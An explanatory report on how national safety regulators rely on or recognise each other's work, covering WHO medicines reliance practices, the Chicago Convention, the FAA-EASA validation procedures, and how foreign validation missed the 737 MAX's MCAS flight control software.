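# Reliance and mutual recognition among national safety regulators

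## Why national regulators rely on one another, and in what forms

A safety regulator is a government body that decides whether a product may be used in its country, and on what conditions. In aviation and medicines, regulators often accept tests, inspections or whole approvals from their counterparts abroad, and they have developed treaties and procedures for this over decades. The government institutes that test advanced AI models now face a similar choice about whether to accept each other's results.

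Passengers and patients cannot judge an aircraft or a drug for themselves, which is why governments entrust the job to a regulator, according to the World Health Organization's guidance *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products*. Each government owes this protection to its own public, but airlines in dozens of countries fly the same model of airliner, and pharmacies in dozens of countries stock the same drug. Dozens of authorities are therefore legally responsible for a product that one company designed.

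If every regulator repeats the whole examination, the company pays for the same tests many times, and patients and airlines wait. Each regulator would also need its own specialists in fields such as flight controls or liver toxicity, who are scarce. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) describes resources as increasingly tight for both regulators and manufacturers as the technology grows more complex. In *Scene Setting*, Sillo (2024) pointed out on behalf of WHO that many countries have limited regulatory capacity but still have to get their people medicines of assured quality. Poverty is only part of the explanation, however. When WHO surveyed medicines regulators, it found that the well-resourced ones in particular used each other's work widely.

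A few bodies appear often in this report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so on behalf of EU member states, and Transport Canada, a federal department, does so in Canada. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and approves medicines for the American market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU, and the European Commission formally decides whether to approve them. WHO, the United Nations health agency, writes guidance for regulators, evaluates their competence, and runs its own product review, which national authorities can use. It does not license products for sale.

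### The forms of cooperation

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicines regulation, where WHO (2021) set it out in its *Good Reliance Practices* guidelines. The terms are easier to understand when arranged by how much judgment a regulator hands over to another.

Regulators that share information exchange inspection findings, reports of side effects or written assessments of a product, but each keeps full authority to decide what to do with them. Even this can be difficult, because the most useful documents often contain commercial secrets. WHO encourages any authority that wants others to use its work to publish its assessment reports in a common language. The authority may need the manufacturer's consent to share unpublished reports.

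Harmonization means that regulators adopt the same technical requirements, so a company can run one set of tests for several of them. Each regulator still reviews the results and draws its own conclusion, but it gives up some of its freedom to demand different tests. Common requirements make every closer form of cooperation easier, though Sillo describes them as helpful rather than necessary. A regulator can use the work of a counterpart whose rules differ, provided it knows where they differ.

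In work-sharing, two or more regulators divide or jointly carry out one assessment. A company might file the same application with several regulators at once. One then reviews the data on manufacturing quality, another the animal studies and another the clinical trials. They discuss the weak points and send the company a combined list of questions, and then each makes its own decision. Each regulator relies on the others' assessments of the parts it did not review, although it can challenge them during the review.

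Reliance goes further, since the other regulator may have finished its work long before. In WHO's definition, the relying regulator "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments performed by another" in reaching its own decision. The regulator whose assessment it uses is called the reference authority. How much work remains for the relying regulator varies. At a minimum, it confirms that the product is the one the reference authority assessed. It may also check whether the foreign conclusions hold under local conditions, or do a shortened review of the data using the foreign report.

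Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision as sufficient, without assessing the product again. WHO classes it as a special, more formal kind of reliance that usually needs binding legal provisions. Under other forms of reliance, a regulator can still say no if it finds the foreign report unconvincing, but a regulator that agrees to recognition gives up that option in advance.

Recognition can be unilateral, when a country accepts foreign decisions without asking for anything in return, or mutual, when two or more regulators accept each other's decisions under an agreement, often a treaty between governments. Mutual recognition delegates no more judgment on any single product than unilateral recognition does, but it binds each side to accept decisions that the other has not yet made. This commitment is presumably why such agreements take so long to reach. According to WHO, the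 partners must first assess each other's regulatory systems and show them to be equivalent, which takes considerable time and money.

Regulators have relied on one another for decades. WHO has run a scheme since 1969 under which countries certify the quality of medicines for importing countries, and EU members began using a mutual recognition procedure for medicines in 1995.

### Who answers for a borrowed judgment

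Under the WHO guidelines, a regulator that relies on another's assessment "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its own decisions. To exercise that responsibility in practice, it needs people who can read a foreign review critically, so WHO insists that reliance does not remove the need for a capable national authority. Governments should adopt reliance to gain efficiency and capacity, not to shrink the regulator.

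This position is somewhat strained, because WHO also accepts that an authority may rely on another for expertise it lacks locally. Such an authority is accountable for a judgment it cannot fully check. The alternatives, a weak review of its own or no medicine, may well be worse. But it is then accountable mainly for choosing the right regulator to trust and for continuing to monitor the product afterwards. This fits WHO's advice that relying authorities should publish a list of their reference authorities and the criteria they used to pick them.

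WHO's August 2020 draft, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), set out the principle that no authority should rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. The final text only recommends going back to the original assessment, and it allows exceptions. There was a good reason for the stricter rule. If regulator B relies on A, and C relies on B, then C's approval looks like a third opinion even though only A has examined the data, and any mistake A made goes uncorrected.

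### One tablet in three countries

Suppose a company in country A develops a new blood-pressure tablet and wants to sell it in B and C as well. B is hot and humid. C is small, and its medicines authority has only a few reviewers.

Under full duplication, the company runs its trials to A's specifications and then runs more wherever the rules of B and C differ. In medicines, the company does most of the testing, while the regulator decides which tests it wants and judges the results. Each of the three authorities reads the entire file and makes its own decision. If the tablet later turns out to damage the liver, each authority answers to its own public for its own review. Duplication causes delay in all three countries. In C, the review might occupy the whole authority for months, and the company may decide that the market is too small to justify an application. The extra spending gives the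 three countries three separate chances to notice the liver problem during review.

Under reliance, A does the full review, and B and C receive its report. They first check that their tablet is the same as the one A reviewed, with the same composition, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient. WHO wants this check in every form of reliance, because a review of one product is poor evidence about a different one. B and C then turn to local questions. B asks for data on whether the tablet stays stable in its climate. C asks about another medicine that many of its patients take, because it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Each authority then makes its own decision, and either can refuse. If A's reviewers overlooked the liver damage, those in B and C have quite possibly overlooked it too. A's approval may explain how the error came about, but B and C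 are still responsible for their own decisions and have to explain them.

Under recognition, the laws of B and C treat A's approval as enough. The company tests the tablet once, A decides, and the other two authorities check only that the product is the one A approved. When the liver cases appear, A's regulator is accountable for the review to A's courts and legislature, and patients in B have very little power to hold it accountable. They can turn to their own government, which never assessed the tablet but has to defend the rule that let it in and how quickly the government responded once doctors began reporting harm.

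The arrangement also has to keep working after approval. Suppose the company switches to a new supplier and A's regulator accepts the change, but B's regulator never hears of it or accepts a different one. Over time, the tablets sold under the same name in the two countries will diverge, and A's assessment will become less useful to B. For this reason, WHO recommends that an authority that relied on another for the first approval continue to do so for later changes and safety monitoring, as long as the product stays the same. It also wants authorities to use the effort they save for work that no foreign regulator can do, such as tracking side effects among their own patients.

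### What the Chicago Convention requires

Mutual recognition of airworthiness certificates is nearly worldwide under a 1944 treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. The convention requires every aircraft that flies internationally to have a certificate of airworthiness from its state of registry, the country where it is registered. Article 33 obliges the other member states to recognize that certificate as valid if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. An airliner registered in Canada can therefore land in Nairobi without Kenyan engineers first examining its design.

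Article 33 is also narrower than it sounds, because a certificate of airworthiness covers only one aircraft and the article deals with aircraft that visit. ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), the annex to the convention that contains the standards, ties recognition to the flight of foreign aircraft into or over a state's territory. One of its stated purposes is to protect other aircraft, third parties and property.

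When a Kenyan airline buys the airliner and moves it to the Kenyan register, Kenya becomes the state of registry. It must then issue or validate a certificate of airworthiness itself, which requires satisfactory evidence that the design meets the airworthiness code Kenya has adopted. The usual evidence is a type certificate, a regulator's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. The first type certificate comes from the state of design, the country responsible for the organization that designed the aircraft.

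Article 33 does not oblige Kenya to accept that type certificate. In 2000, when ICAO was preparing to add type certificates to the annex, its Air Navigation Commission noted that the state of design and the state of registry may be different countries with independent responsibilities. The rules on issuing type certificates therefore fall outside the "minimum standards" that trigger recognition under Article 33. Those standards would in any case be a weak basis for accepting a whole design, because they state broad objectives and leave the detail to national codes. Two countries can both comply and still set different requirements for the same wing.

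States may not always follow Article 33, even for the certificates and licenses it covers. In *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, South Africa argued that states still required foreign certificate holders to obtain near-identical local approvals, and that existing agreements usually favored developed countries. The paper presents one government's complaint and offers no figures, but it suggests that a legal duty to recognize has not produced trust by itself.

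ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) lists three ways for a state of registry to get its evidence on a foreign design, which roughly parallel the three outcomes for the tablet. It can certify the design itself from the beginning. It can validate the design, which means issuing its own approval after a review that it typically limits to the points where its requirements differ from those of the state of design. Or it can accept the original certificate. The state may choose any of these, but ICAO strongly favors relying on the original certification. It says that repeating the full examination is "neither expected nor encouraged", and that countries without an aircraft industry, which often lack the engineers for a technical review, should accept the existing certification directly. Large authorities with their own engineers mostly validate, and the FAA and EASA have detailed rules about which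 parts of each other's work to re-examine.

Whichever way it chooses, the state of registry has the overall duty to keep the aircraft on its register airworthy. ICAO states explicitly that it keeps this duty even when it hands tasks to other states or to approved organizations. When an aircraft first joins the register, the state of registry notifies the state of design, which then sends it mandatory safety information on an ongoing basis. The state of registry must either adopt that information or assess it and take appropriate action.

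The EU has taken this separation of tasks from responsibility a step further. EASA issues type certificates for the member states, but it cannot be a state of design because it is not a state. According to EASA's *Compatibility of the transfer of regulatory tasks to the Agency*, the agency performs the tasks of that role, while the member state concerned keeps the formal responsibility under ICAO's rules. EU law also binds that state to the agency's decision, so it is responsible to other countries for a certificate it did not issue and cannot refuse.

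## How the FAA and EASA decide which aircraft approvals to re-examine

The rules for dividing work between the FAA and EASA come from a safety agreement that the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, signed in 2008. Its preamble states the aims of keeping aviation safe worldwide and sparing industry the cost of "redundant regulatory oversight" (EASA, *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, 2025). The agreement entered into force on May 1, 2011 (European Commission, 2019). A joint Bilateral Oversight Board supervises it and can amend its annexes. The board's *Decision N˚ 0009* (2021), for example, replaced a paragraph about the body that manages cooperation on certification.

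The working rules are in a lower-level document, the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (TIP). The current version, Revision 7, took effect on November 18, 2023, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* web page. The agencies amended it on June 10, 2025, mostly to reduce the paperwork for exported parts.

The certificating authority originally approves a design, and the validating authority approves it for import. The FAA certificates Boeing aircraft and EASA validates them, while the roles are reversed for Airbus.

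Under the TIP, each authority gives the other's certifications the same validity as its own. Their rules differ in places, so each authority has its own certification basis for each project, the set of requirements the design must meet to get its approval. The certificating authority checks the design against its own basis and, for most of the project, against the validating authority's basis too. This is more demanding for the two authorities than reliance was in the earlier tablet example, because each has to know the other's rules well enough to apply them.

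Revision 7 slightly changed the legal status of the judgments each authority makes on the other's behalf. The previous revision (FAA and EASA, 2019) called them "findings". Revision 7 mostly calls them "recommendations for findings", which leaves the formal finding to the validating authority. The practical difference is probably small, since a recommendation has the same validity as if the validating authority had made it.

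### Three routes to a second approval

Acceptance is the lightest route because the validating authority issues no approval of its own and the company does not apply for one. It covers minor design changes, which have no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. It also covers most repair designs, equipment that one authority has approved against a published performance standard, and many American replacement parts from independent makers. Some major changes also qualify, if they come from the holder of the original approval, fall into the category called "Basic", and need no new or revised certificate. The certificating authority approves these changes against both authorities' certification bases, and the validating authority then treats them as approved.

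Streamlined validation is for Basic projects that need a new or revised certificate. The certificating authority sends the validating authority a description of the product, its own certificate, and a statement that it has examined and tested the design and found that it meets the validating authority's requirements. The validating authority can check that the package is complete and cites the correct certification basis, but it has no technical involvement. It must issue its certificate within 15 working days of a complete application for a design change, or 20 for a type certificate.

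Technical validation, the route for "Non-Basic" projects, is the only one that allows the validating authority's engineers to review the design before approval. They concentrate on selected parts of it.

Acceptance is mutual recognition in the sense used earlier. Streamlined validation is nearly the same, because the validating authority does not make its own judgment about the design. The certificate is still useful because the authority learns from the application about changed operating limits or maintenance requirements, which it needs to know if it later has to order a safety fix. Technical validation is closer to reliance in the strict sense.

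The FAA and EASA built this system to reduce duplicate work. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* (2018) describes Revision 6, in force from March 2018, as the first milestone of a "validation improvement roadmap" that the two authorities had signed two years earlier. Revision 6 also introduced the Basic type certificate, limited to piston engines and propellers.

### What makes a project Non-Basic

A new airplane, helicopter or jet engine is always Non-Basic. A new piston engine or propeller is Basic unless the certification basis of either authority includes, or is likely to include, one of three things that neither has applied before:

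- a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel or unusual feature that the existing standards do not adequately cover;
- an exemption, which EASA calls a deviation, releasing the applicant from a requirement;
- a finding of equivalent safety, which lets the applicant meet the purpose of a requirement in a different way.

Changes to existing designs are much more common than new types. By January 2022 the FAA had approved over 75,000 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing aircraft, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.) A major change is Non-Basic if it meets any of ten criteria:

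- It affects a subject on the validating authority's list of Safety Emphasis Items.
- Either certification basis includes a new or amended special condition, exemption or finding of equivalent safety.
- The certificating authority classifies the change as "significant", a formal category for changes so large that the latest standards apply in principle.
- It affects certain airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders to correct an unsafe condition, that the validating authority issued.
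- The applicant wants to show compliance by a method that the two authorities have not previously agreed on.
- It involves new technology.
- It involves a novel use of existing technology.
- It affects noise or emissions in ways that the TIP specifies.
- It appreciably affects the operational data that EASA approves with the design, such as the minimum training for pilots.
- The certificating authority designates it as Non-Basic for any other reason.

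The FAA and EASA define novelty narrowly. Technology counts as new only if it is new to the validating authority as a whole, so its engineers cannot reopen a subject just because they have not worked on it themselves. Their managers have to tell them what colleagues have already seen. A novel use must be one that "causes the precepts of the technology to be questioned", and putting a familiar device on a particular product line for the first time does not automatically qualify. These definitions prevent a lot of repeated review. To classify a project, the certificating authority must also know what its foreign counterpart has experience with.

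The tenth criterion is a catch-all that only the certificating authority can use. A validating authority that wants to be sure of seeing a certain type of change has to put the subject on its list of Safety Emphasis Items in advance, and that list must be public.

A subject can get onto the list in four ways. First, it may involve a new standard or a significant difference between the two sets of standards, provided that at least one authority has little experience of applying it, it matters to the whole product or a critical feature, and it requires engineering judgment. Second, the authorities may interpret a requirement differently, or lack adequate guidance on it, to a degree that affects safety. Third, the validating authority may have identified the subject through a data-driven risk analysis. Fourth, the subject may be linked to a known safety problem on which the authority has acted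 or is about to act.

Differences of interpretation are the least obvious of these, because two authorities can adopt identical wording and still expect different designs. In its list for large airplanes, EASA (2025) gives the example of the cockpit indication for lift and drag devices, such as wing flaps. The American and European requirements are the same, but it emerged after an accident investigation that the FAA accepts the position of the pilot's lever as the indication. EASA wants feedback from the device itself, because the lever shows only what the pilot has commanded.

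Most differences between the written standards, by contrast, are not on the list. The authorities publish them separately and expect the certificating authority to apply them with the validating authority's "full confidence". They also divide the Safety Emphasis Items into two parts. An item in Part 1 makes a project Non-Basic. When the validating authority is confident that its counterpart understands a special method and will apply it correctly, it can move the item to Part 2. The applicant must still follow the method, but the item no longer triggers a technical validation. The TIP calls for frequent revision of the lists to shorten them.

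### The certificating authority's classification stands

The applicant proposes a classification, the certificating authority verifies it, and the validating authority must proceed with it. If the validating authority doubts the classification, it can mark the project for a later audit but cannot move it to another route in the meantime. On a streamlined validation, it may review the classification only after it has issued its own certificate. Even if the audit shows that the project should have been classified as Non-Basic, the authority should not use the result to question the certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental requirements.

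The validating authority cannot reclassify projects because it could then send any of them to technical validation, and companies would again have to plan for two full reviews. Engineers tend to find reasons to look at things, so they would probably reclassify projects often if they could.

But the rule depends on the manufacturer and the certificating authority to recognize which features deserve a second look. If both underestimate a feature, they will probably fail to flag it, as happened under earlier rules with a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The criteria work better for features that are visibly new or already controversial than for those that everyone involved in the original certification considers routine.

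### Technical validation step by step

A company can ask for validation when the first certification is complete or well advanced (which the TIP calls sequential validation), or apply to both authorities at about the same time (concurrent validation). In sequential validation, the company may find out late that the second authority's rules require a design change or more tests. Concurrent validation lets the authorities deal with those requirements while the company is still developing the aircraft. They can also agree on a single certification basis, or share work by letting the validating authority make some compliance determinations for both.

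The certificating authority sends an application package that describes the design in detail and identifies the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. The package also sets out the proposed requirements, how the company will show that it meets them, the novel or unusual features, and every special condition and exemption. It lists the issue papers, which record the questions the certificating authority had to resolve before approval. (EASA's equivalent is the Certification Review Item.) The validating authority acknowledges the application within 10 working days and asks for any missing information within 30. If it is satisfied with the package, the validating authority can stop there and request the final compliance statement.

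If an approval goes through familiarization, the company and the certificating authority present the design, its intended use and the differences between the two certification bases to the validating authority. The validating authority's engineers use this stage to decide which items need their attention. They concentrate on the general methods for showing compliance, including the assumptions and critical parameters behind them, and do not yet review test plans or witness tests.

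For a new airplane, familiarization typically includes flights by the validating authority's own test pilots. The pilots look for compliance problems that were not apparent before there was an aircraft to fly, and they learn what they need to set training requirements and support the aircraft in service. The flights are not meant to repeat tests that the certificating authority has already done.

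The validating authority drafts a work plan after reading the application and refines it during familiarization. The plan sets out the certification basis and lists the areas in which the authority will take part, each of which must fall under the applicable Non-Basic criteria. The authority's management approves the first version and any later expansion. In all other areas, the certificating authority verifies compliance with the validating authority's rules on its behalf.

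If the validating authority includes an area outside the criteria in its review, the certificating authority is supposed to challenge it through the dispute procedure. This is unusual among safety regulators because it gives the authority under review a duty to limit the scope of the review.

Even when an item is on the work plan, the validating authority must rely on its counterpart "to the maximum extent possible" and justify each compliance document it wants to review, including test reports. The justification is usually that the issue is new to the authority and calls for judgment, or that it is sensitive because of an accident or incident involving a similar design. If the authorities have already applied the same special condition in a similar context, the validating authority only does the administrative work of extending it to the new project. A new method of showing compliance makes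 a change Non-Basic, mainly so that the validating authority knows about the method, but does not automatically justify a request for the data.

When the validating authority has finished the activities in its plan, it notifies the certificating authority in writing. The certificating authority completes its own certification and then certifies that the design complies with the validating authority's certification basis. The validating authority can then issue its approval. So even after a technical validation, EASA's certificate for a Boeing depends heavily on the FAA's statement that the design meets European rules.

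Operational data and environmental requirements are exceptions to the usual process. EASA approves both the design and a set of operational data, which includes minimum training for pilots and maintenance staff. The FAA has an equivalent for only one part of that data, the master list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The two authorities have an optional joint procedure for that list, but EASA's own experts review the rest. When a project is Non-Basic because of noise or emissions, the company normally submits its test plans to the validating authority at least 90 days ahead, and that authority's staff or representatives witness the tests. The authorities can instead agree to let the certificating authority make the environmental findings. Otherwise, the validating authority may supervise a noise test more closely than most safety tests.

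### A repair, a propeller and a touch screen

Suppose a repair shop in Ohio patches a cracked plastic fairing on a US-registered Boeing 737, and the owner later sells the aircraft to an airline in Ireland. The repair is minor because even a poor job would not appreciably affect the aircraft's strength or handling. EASA has validated the 737, and the repair data came from Boeing, the American holder of the type certificate, so EASA accepts the data without an application.

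Repairs involve a purer form of recognition than Basic design changes. The FAA would still have checked a Basic design change against European requirements, but no one has to make a finding against EASA's certification basis for a repair. In its own system, EASA requires a design approval for all repair data, while the FAA lets repairers carry out minor repairs using data that is only "acceptable". EASA nevertheless treats the American data as approved. If the shop had devised the repair itself, EASA would accept the data as long as a US maintenance organization had determined, under the FAA's system, that it was acceptable.

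Both agencies limit which repairs they accept. A European maintenance organization working on an aircraft already on a European register generally has to use EASA's approval process, although it can use minor-repair data previously used on a US-registered aircraft. The FAA accepts repair designs that EASA has approved, but in an area covered by an FAA airworthiness directive, it accepts them only if the directive allows it.

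Suppose a German company designs a propeller and wants to sell it in the United States. EASA, the certificating authority, finds that existing standards cover the design and that neither authority needs a new special condition, exemption or finding of equivalent safety. The propeller is therefore Basic. EASA certifies that it meets the American requirements, and the FAA has 20 working days to issue a type certificate without reviewing the engineering.

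If the blades had an unusual feature that required a new special condition, the same propeller would be Non-Basic and the FAA could examine that feature. For a new propeller, new technology matters only if it leads to one of those three regulatory steps, whereas for a change to an airliner it is a separate criterion. Installing the propeller on an airplane would be a separate change to the airplane's design, with its own classification.

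In the third case, an American company wants to replace the knobs and buttons in an airliner's cockpit with a touch screen. The FAA has to classify the change as Non-Basic because EASA has a Part 1 item on touch screens that replace physical controls in large airplanes. This applies even though touch screens are familiar technology and both authorities may have seen them in cockpits before. EASA is concerned about the pilots' workload, how much attention the screen requires, and the chance of an error or accidental input. In turbulence, pilots can find a knob by touch more easily than a control on a flat screen.

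EASA's work plan might therefore cover the tests in which pilots use the screen under pressure. If its specialists want the full test report, they have to explain why and get their management's approval. The FAA remains responsible for the rest of the installation, such as the strength of the brackets, unless it meets another criterion. EASA's broader item on human factors applies only to new types, derivatives and significant changes. If the screen changes what pilots need to learn, EASA reviews the training data itself. Finally, the FAA certifies that the modified cockpit meets EASA's certification basis, and EASA issues its approval.

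### How the authorities maintain confidence

Each authority must tell the other about significant changes to its legal responsibilities, organization, standards or production oversight. It must also report changes in which functions it delegates and to what kinds of organizations. The other authority can then ask for a meeting to discuss whether the TIP needs amending.

The validating authority also audits samples of the approvals that it did not review. Each year, it selects accepted approvals to audit from a list that its counterpart provides. For streamlined validations, it checks whether the project was correctly classified as Basic. The auditors work at their own desks and can request the full application package. The authorities use the results to revise the TIP, update the Safety Emphasis Items and decide what training their staff need. Sampling can reveal a pattern of misclassification,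 but it happens after approval and mainly checks whether each side followed the TIP.

The FAA and EASA also record how many Basic and Non-Basic projects they receive and how long each approval takes. For Non-Basic projects, they count the validating authority's working hours. For new types, they add flight hours and the number of new issue papers. These figures measure effort or speed, which fits the stated purpose of reducing the validating authority's involvement, but they cannot show whether that involvement has fallen too far. Hours might fall because the authorities have learned, with good reason, to trust each other, or because the validating authority has stopped checking things it should check.

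The Certification Oversight Board, made up of managers from both authorities, reviews these figures annually. It is responsible for keeping the TIP working and discusses major differences in standards that come up during projects. It is also the highest level for resolving disputes within the TIP. If the two project managers disagree, the matter goes to their supervisors and then up through management to the board, which can settle it or refer it to specialists from both sides. If the problem is likely to recur, the authorities can take it to a group that also includes the Canadian and Brazilian regulators.

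When authorities disagree about what a rule means, the TIP gives the final decision to the authority that wrote it. But EASA officials told GAO that the certificating authority's interpretation should prevail unless the validating authority has recorded the difference in interpretation as a Safety Emphasis Item. The two positions may be compatible if an authority that leaves a subject off its list of Safety Emphasis Items is assumed to trust the other authority's interpretation.

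Either authority can end the TIP on 90 days' written notice, and work already done under it remains valid. Ending the TIP is a slow and drastic remedy for an authority that has lost confidence in one aspect of the other's work. The audits and the board are meant to deal with problems well before then.

### How the FAA and EASA review manufacturers' work

The TIP commits each authority to recognize the other's whole certification system, including the work that the other leaves to manufacturers. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress asked for a comparison of the two systems. GAO published it in June 2022, using FAA documents and interviews and, for much of the European side, written answers from EASA. GAO found the certification activities and standards largely similar, but the two authorities supervise manufacturers differently.

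Under US law, the FAA is responsible for determining that a design complies, but it can delegate this task to approved units of the manufacturer's employees. For large airliners, it has typically delegated 90 percent or more of the determinations. In Europe, the manufacturer's approved design organization is responsible for showing and verifying compliance, under EASA's oversight. Both authorities therefore depend heavily on company engineers. According to EASA officials, however, EASA prohibits these engineers from verifying a design they have worked on, and the FAA does not.

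The final reviews also differ. The FAA checks that the certification package is complete and looks at compliance determinations in high-risk areas, but it does not customarily review their technical basis independently. EASA's engineers select compliance findings according to risk and evaluate their technical basis. EASA also audits how the manufacturer designs its airplanes, while the FAA audits only the work of showing compliance.

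These differences matter for validation because an FAA compliance statement may rest on a judgment by a Boeing employee that no FAA engineer has examined in depth. EASA accepts that possibility when it accepts the American system. GAO compared policies and procedures but could not tell whether safety outcomes differed appreciably, so its comparison does not show that European certificates are safer.

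The FAA's and EASA's written standards differ less than their supervision does. In a comparison of 421 sections of US rules, the FAA found 48 requirements that EASA did not have. EASA found 63 of its own that were missing from the US rules. For example, the FAA requires an airliner to be able to land safely after an 8-pound bird hits the tail, while EASA's standard specifies a 4-pound bird. Representatives of Boeing and Airbus said their companies design to the stricter requirement, so many of these gaps probably have little effect on the aircraft airlines buy.

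Reliance has not always made the second approval cheap. EASA charges manufacturers for its certification work, whereas the FAA gets federal funding and was not charging comparable fees in 2022. GAO had earlier reported that EASA charged American companies up to 95 percent of the cost of certifying a similar European product from scratch. EASA and the FAA told GAO that the Bilateral Oversight Board was taking steps that might lower fees for some activities.

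The American system was also changing while GAO studied it. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors, including how pilots will respond to a system, before delegating certification work on critical design features of a large airliner.

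## The 737 MAX: what foreign validation missed, and the separate reviews that followed

EASA did not re-examine the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight control software on the 737 MAX. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines are larger than those on the previous model, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. In a summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) explained that near a stall or in a tight turn, these engines made the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, meaning the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the flaps were retracted and a pilot was flying by hand.

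The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one, so a single false reading could set it off. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but when they released the switches, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column alone.

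Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, with 157. All 346 died. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor. A different crew had encountered the same fault on that aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's motor. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff while the right one showed 15.3, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

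### From following the FAA to acting before it

On November 7, 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabilizer that moved on its own. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day. Transport Canada adopted it a day later, according to the New Democratic Party's *Study on the Aircraft Certification Process*, a supplementary opinion to a Canadian parliamentary report. The FAA had concluded from the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could identify it and handle it with existing procedures.

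Foreign regulators were not well placed to question that conclusion. The FAA was taking part in the Indonesian investigation, and ICAO's rules barred it from sharing the investigation's findings without Indonesia's consent. Other countries therefore depended on the state of design to judge the risk by its own methods and act in their interest.

After the second crash they stopped waiting. In EASA's chronology, the main authorities acted in this order:

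- On March 11, 2019, China told its airlines to stop flying the 737-8, the first MAX model. The FAA informed foreign authorities the same day that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS.
- On March 12, EASA suspended all flights of the 737-8 and the longer 737-9 in Europe, including those of foreign airlines.
- On March 13, Canada closed its airspace to the MAX, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States.

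The FAA says it waited for evidence linking the two accidents. It finished analyzing satellite tracking data early on March 13, and the same day wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. EASA had already grounded the aircraft because the crashes appeared similar. It probably knew no more than the FAA but was willing to act on less evidence. No third MAX crashed in the intervening day, so the difference had no visible consequence, but it shows that a validating authority can stop flights before the certificating authority is convinced.

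### What EASA examined before approving the MAX

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA on June 28, 2012, to approve the MAX as a new version of an aircraft they had both certified long before. Under Revision 5 of the TIP, then in force, EASA's team concentrated on the main novelties it knew of, new compliance questions, and differences between European and American rules.

That led EASA to look closely at the installation of the new engines, the new cockpit displays, and the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift), which Boeing had switched from mechanical to electronic control. EASA also examined the separation of electrical wiring, cybersecurity, the damage that a burst tire or failed wheel could do, and how pilots would manage unreliable airspeed readings. Both authorities approved the 737-8 in March 2017. EASA approved the 737-9 in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash.

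MCAS was not among the subjects EASA selected. EASA's report says the system was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either a novel or a critical function. The wording leaves unclear whether Boeing or the FAA should have highlighted it, and suggests that EASA may have known of MCAS without knowing why it mattered.

The explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for everything EASA missed. EASA's list included both unreliable airspeed and wiring. Yet simulator tests after the crashes showed that the unreliable-airspeed procedure from the original validation overloaded the crew, and the wires that controlled the stabilizer were found to be too close together. EASA presumably examined some airspeed failures and some wiring, but not the ones that later proved important. Adding MCAS to the work plan would have improved the chance of finding its defects, but it is hard to say by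 how much.

### Why the FAA could not warn EASA

The best account of how MCAS escaped attention comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up in 2019. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the panel. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX.

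The panel worked from about May to September 2019. It met in person for four weeks, heard from FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents held by Boeing. The terms of reference for the resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), were narrow. The FAA asked about the certification of the flight control system, not the whole aircraft, and did not want the panel's advice on when the MAX should fly again. American export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations also restricted the evidence. The findings are the team's, but members did not have to agree on recommendations, so some of these may represent a minority view.

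Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. But the MAX version differed in important ways and changed during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behavior near a stall. The stabilizer has less effect at low speeds, so MCAS had to move it farther. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update its safety assessment for the change. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the later software, including the version that went into service.

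The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS. Boeing had split its description of the system among several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG papers, and sent them to separate groups. Even a careful reader would not have learned from them which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the relevant safety documents, but later delegated it to Boeing employees. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while the Boeing unit with delegated authority had about 1,500 people.

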